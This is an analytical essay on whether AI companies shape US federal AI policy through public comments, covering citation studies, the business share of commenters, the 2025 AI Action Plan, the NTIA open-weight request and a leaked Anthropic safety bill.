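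A company's success also depends on what it asks for. The clearest successes in this research are shorter waiting periods, later deadlines, deleted requirements and updates to old rules. An agency can grant these without abandoning its main policy or starting over with a new proposal. There is much less evidence that comments get agencies to reverse a central decision, although a company that won that decision before the proposal would have no reason to ask for a reversal.

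In the SEC results, companies that wrote their own comments fared well, and law firms fared even better. Trade associations were cited but had no clear advantage in outcomes. One possible reason is that a company can describe its own costs in detail, while an association has to write something all its members can accept. That explanation is untested, and the SEC's governance rules are an unusual case because managers are partly defending themselves against their own shareholders. Still, a trade association's letter doesn't necessarily carry the combined weight of its members.

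## Predicting industry influence on federal AI consultations

The studies of business influence mostly cover binding rules on subjects such as air pollution, transportation and stock trading. Federal agencies have mainly asked open questions about AI instead of proposing rules. Anyone who uses the 2006 result to predict that industry will shape AI policy therefore has to assume that the result also holds when agencies ask open questions.

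### The prediction in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Businesses supply most of the comments that carry weight with officials.
2. Agencies change policy in response to those comments.
3. Requests for information (RFIs) work in much the same way as notice-and-comment rulemaking.
4. Federal AI policy will therefore lean toward what industry asks for in its comments.

If the three premises are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. Even if one is false, policy could still lean toward industry for another reason, such as private lobbying.

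For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture US regulation. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews and advocacy in 13. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak regulation or none. The interviews provide informed opinions about how companies seek influence, but they don't measure what companies obtained. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane and colleagues, 2026) for the view that capture can work through the production and framing of evidence, and through the media.

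*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives a reason to believe the first premise. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and in AI those people often work for the dominant technology companies. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI also threatens the interests of schools, health care, banks, lawyers and media companies, which gives them reasons to try to influence regulators too. Many of these are also businesses, so even if the 2006 result applied fully to AI, we could not use it to predict whether AI developers or newspaper publishers would win a dispute over copyright.

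The prediction remains informal. Tran and colleagues cite the 2006 study but make no forecast from it, and no published version of the prediction seems to specify what outcome would prove it wrong.

### Who supplies the evidence

Tran and colleagues provide the best test of the first premise. They gathered 13,698 comments from 40 AI-related dockets at ten agencies, choosing only dockets that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, along with copies from mass comment campaigns and files they couldn't read, which left 2,664 substantial comments. Their main statistical table lists only 26 dockets. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the output against comments they had annotated by hand.

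Individual companies filed 709 of these comments, more than any other group. The study counts trade associations and coalitions separately. In comments of the same length, companies cited fewer sources than every other kind of organization.

| Commenter | Citations at equal length, compared with companies | Estimated citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 2.5 |
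| Companies | — | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society organizations | 2.3 times | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.4 times | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues interpret this as a possible division of labor in which companies write informally and their associations supply the legal and government material. Counting associations with companies would narrow the citation gap between business and everyone else.

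By the study's estimates, universities cite about 2.4 times as many sources as companies in comments of equal length, and doubling a comment's length also multiplies its citations by about 2.4. If a company's comment is twice as long as a university's, an official reading the docket will therefore find about as many sources cited in each.

These results count against one version of the first premise, that companies overwhelm agencies with documented evidence that nobody else can match. They are weaker evidence on whether companies supply the information that officials need most. A developer may cite nothing when it reports how long a safety test takes on its own models, yet no university could supply that figure. In the air-toxics rules, companies mattered largely because they had unpublished data on their own plants, and a count of citations would have missed most of it.

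Tran and colleagues also call companies "issue advocates," who narrow the choices before officials, and civil society groups "honest brokers," who broaden them. These labels go beyond the evidence, because the study didn't examine what any citation was for. An advocacy group can, for example, cite forty sources that all support the same conclusion. The researchers also could not test whether well-documented comments had more effect than others, because many of the dockets have not led to regulation, which left no policy outcome to measure.

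### How large a share of the comments comes from business

The 2006 study found that business influence grew with businesses' share of the commenters, so a forecast for AI needs an estimate of that share. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to classify the 10,068 published responses to the AI Action Plan consultation. They discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague, leaving 9,583. Large technology companies submitted 16 of these, and smaller ones, including venture capital firms, submitted 249. The other 9,318 went into a "civil society" category, which covers individuals and nonprofits but also trade associations and companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo.

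Technology companies therefore sent 265 of 9,583 responses, or 2.8%. This share varies widely between consultations and counting methods. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted 326 commenters on the 2024 request about open-weight models, including 30 companies and nine trade associations.

| Consultation | Who counts as business | Who counts as a commenter | Business share |
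|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan | Technology companies | Everyone with a substantive response | 2.8% (265 of 9,583) |
| 40 AI dockets | Companies | Authors of comments of two pages or more | 26.6% (709 of 2,664) |
| 40 AI dockets | Companies | The same, plus authors of short comments | 5.4% (709 of 13,116) |
| Open-weight models | Companies and trade associations | Everyone | 12.0% (39 of 326) |
| Open-weight models | Companies and trade associations | Organizations only | 45.9% (39 of 85) |

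The third row is based on the assumption that no company wrote any of the short comments. This is roughly right, because individuals wrote about 80% of them and most of the rest were form comments.

The 2006 result would predict little business influence if the business share is 3% and a good deal if it is 46%, although the companies and their comments are the same in both cases. The higher figures are probably closer to what the 2006 study measured. The rules it covered drew about fifty comments each, so few can have attracted large numbers of private citizens, and later research suggests that mass comments have little effect anyway. But choosing the organizations-only figure because mass comments have little effect assumes that officials discount individuals, which is part of what the prediction is supposed to establish.

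The Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, provides a rough check on whether officials followed the majority of responses. Civil society responses outnumbered those from technology companies by 35 to 1. Hundreds of them expressed deep opposition to the direction of AI development, and many described training on creative work as theft. The plan aims to speed up AI development, which suggests that officials did not follow the head count.

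### What companies asked for and what the plan contains

Carvão and colleagues read 45 responses closely and quote many of the companies' requests. Their paper came out a month before the plan, so they could not compare the requests with it. The table below does so for five issues. The copyright requests come from the companies' own responses.

| Issue | What companies asked for | What the plan contains | Result |
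|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms wanted federal law to override them | Steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, but no override | Partial match |
| Copyright | OpenAI and Google wanted legal protection for training on copyrighted works | No recommendation on training | Miss |
| Open models | Meta, IBM and Cloudflare wanted open models to circulate freely; Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some model weights | Encouragement of open models, and no export restriction on weights | Match for Meta, IBM and Cloudflare; miss for Anthropic |
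| Chip exports | Anthropic wanted tighter controls; the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepted targeted ones but warned against heavy burdens | Stricter enforcement, including ways to verify where chips are | Match for Anthropic |
| Testing | Anthropic wanted mandatory tests for national security risks; IBM and ServiceNow favored voluntary measures | Government evaluation of frontier models in partnership with developers, with no mandate | Match for IBM and ServiceNow; partial match for Anthropic |

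Companies disagreed on the last three issues. Meta argued that export controls on open weights would weaken the United States and help China, while Anthropic warned that the theft of a single frontier model could undo the whole system of export controls. When companies take both sides of an issue, almost any plan will match a request from one of them, so counting those matches as industry influence would make the prediction nearly impossible to refute.

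The issues on which companies agreed are more informative. Carvão and colleagues found that large technology firms and venture capitalists both wanted federal law to override state AI laws, but the plan offered considerably less. This is weak evidence against industry influence, because a White House plan can't override state law by itself, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 three weeks earlier to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Companies got more of what they wanted in December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, without a comment period.

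Companies also broadly agreed on infrastructure. Amazon, for instance, asked the government to remove permitting barriers and expand the power supply. The plan devotes one of its three main parts to infrastructure and recommends faster permits for data centers. This is probably the clearest match between a widely shared industry request and the final text.

The plan gave neither artists nor AI companies a recommendation on copyright. Tran and colleagues reproduce one form letter from artists who objected to the "special carve outs" that OpenAI and Google were seeking. In a speech on the day the plan was released, Trump sided with the companies, saying that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book. A researcher who studied only the plan's text would record that the companies did not get what they wanted on copyright, and would miss Trump's support for them.

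### Why matches do not show influence

The administration had chosen its direction before anyone commented. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed the order that called for the Action Plan, titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence." When many companies asked for light regulation and American leadership in March, they were asking for what the President had already ordered in January.

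Some of the officials in charge also came from the industry. The January order assigned the plan to three officials, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Michael Kratsios, a former executive at the AI company Scale AI. They may have agreed with the companies without reading any of the responses. If so, industry views reached the plan through appointments rather than comments.

Because the consultation had no draft, researchers also can't tell whether officials wrote a sentence in February or added it after reading a response in April.

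A match between the plan and an unusual request is much better evidence of influence than a shared enthusiasm for American leadership. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which companies would exchange warnings about security threats. The plan recommends a center of the same name, led by the Department of Homeland Security. But finance, health care and other industries have had such centers for years, so officials could easily have thought of one for AI themselves. True Ventures also asked for a law limiting companies' liability, which the plan doesn't propose.

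Researchers could learn more by looking for specific requests that only one side made, that went against the administration's stated position, and that later appeared in the plan. Emails or early drafts showing when officials added a passage would be even better evidence. Both kinds of evidence could show influence but not capture, for the reasons Carpenter gives.

### The request on open-weight models

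In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) consulted the public on open-weight models through an RFI. According to Aaronson and Moreno, individuals made up 74% of the 326 commenters, and a third of those individuals were anonymous. NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most participants answered only a few. It publicized the request mainly through speeches at Washington think tanks and a notice in the *Federal Register*.

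In its report, the agency acknowledged that it had sought comments but did not show how they had affected its conclusions. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials did little with what the public told them. A narrower conclusion is safer, because an agency can use a comment without saying so. The anonymous commenters strongly favored open models, and the agency recommended monitoring those models instead of restricting them. This recommendation fits the commenters' views well, but Meta and IBM favor open models too, so the match alone isn't enough to tell which group, if any, persuaded the agency.

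Influence is easier to study in a similar Australian consultation, because researchers can check the government's response against the submissions. Australia's industry department received 510 submissions in 2023 and published an interim response that linked concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group on AI safeguards. The response addressed suggestions from particular commenters, including Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and one anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno still judged Australia unresponsive because they saw little change in policy.

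The second and third premises are therefore the weakest parts of the prediction. Even in rulemaking, the findings of Love and of Fan and Yao leave it uncertain how often comments change the text. Agencies don't have to respond to comments on an RFI, so there is less reason to expect those comments to change the result and less of a record to show whether they did.

### Influence outside the docket

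Companies can also shape AI policy through lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, where Tran and colleagues think industry's advantage is much greater than in comments. For example, Anthropic had been circulating a confidential AI safety bill among lawmakers before Politico published it on October 16, 2026.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Among federal agencies, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a court order. Independent evaluators would assess developers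 and their models, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In its Action Plan response, Anthropic had said developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks. The draft bill is consistent with that, but it also sets detailed limits on what the government could do with a bad test result, and these limits matter a great deal to the company and its critics.

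Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026. He credits the draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape control. But its evaluators could certify themselves, and a court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

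One of Hashim's criticisms is that the draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Without that power, the department could not propose rules on either subject for the public to comment on. A company can affect the outcome more by persuading Congress to withhold rulemaking power than by submitting any comment.

Circulating a bill is only an attempt at influence. After safety advocates attacked the draft, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The advocates could respond only because someone had leaked the text.
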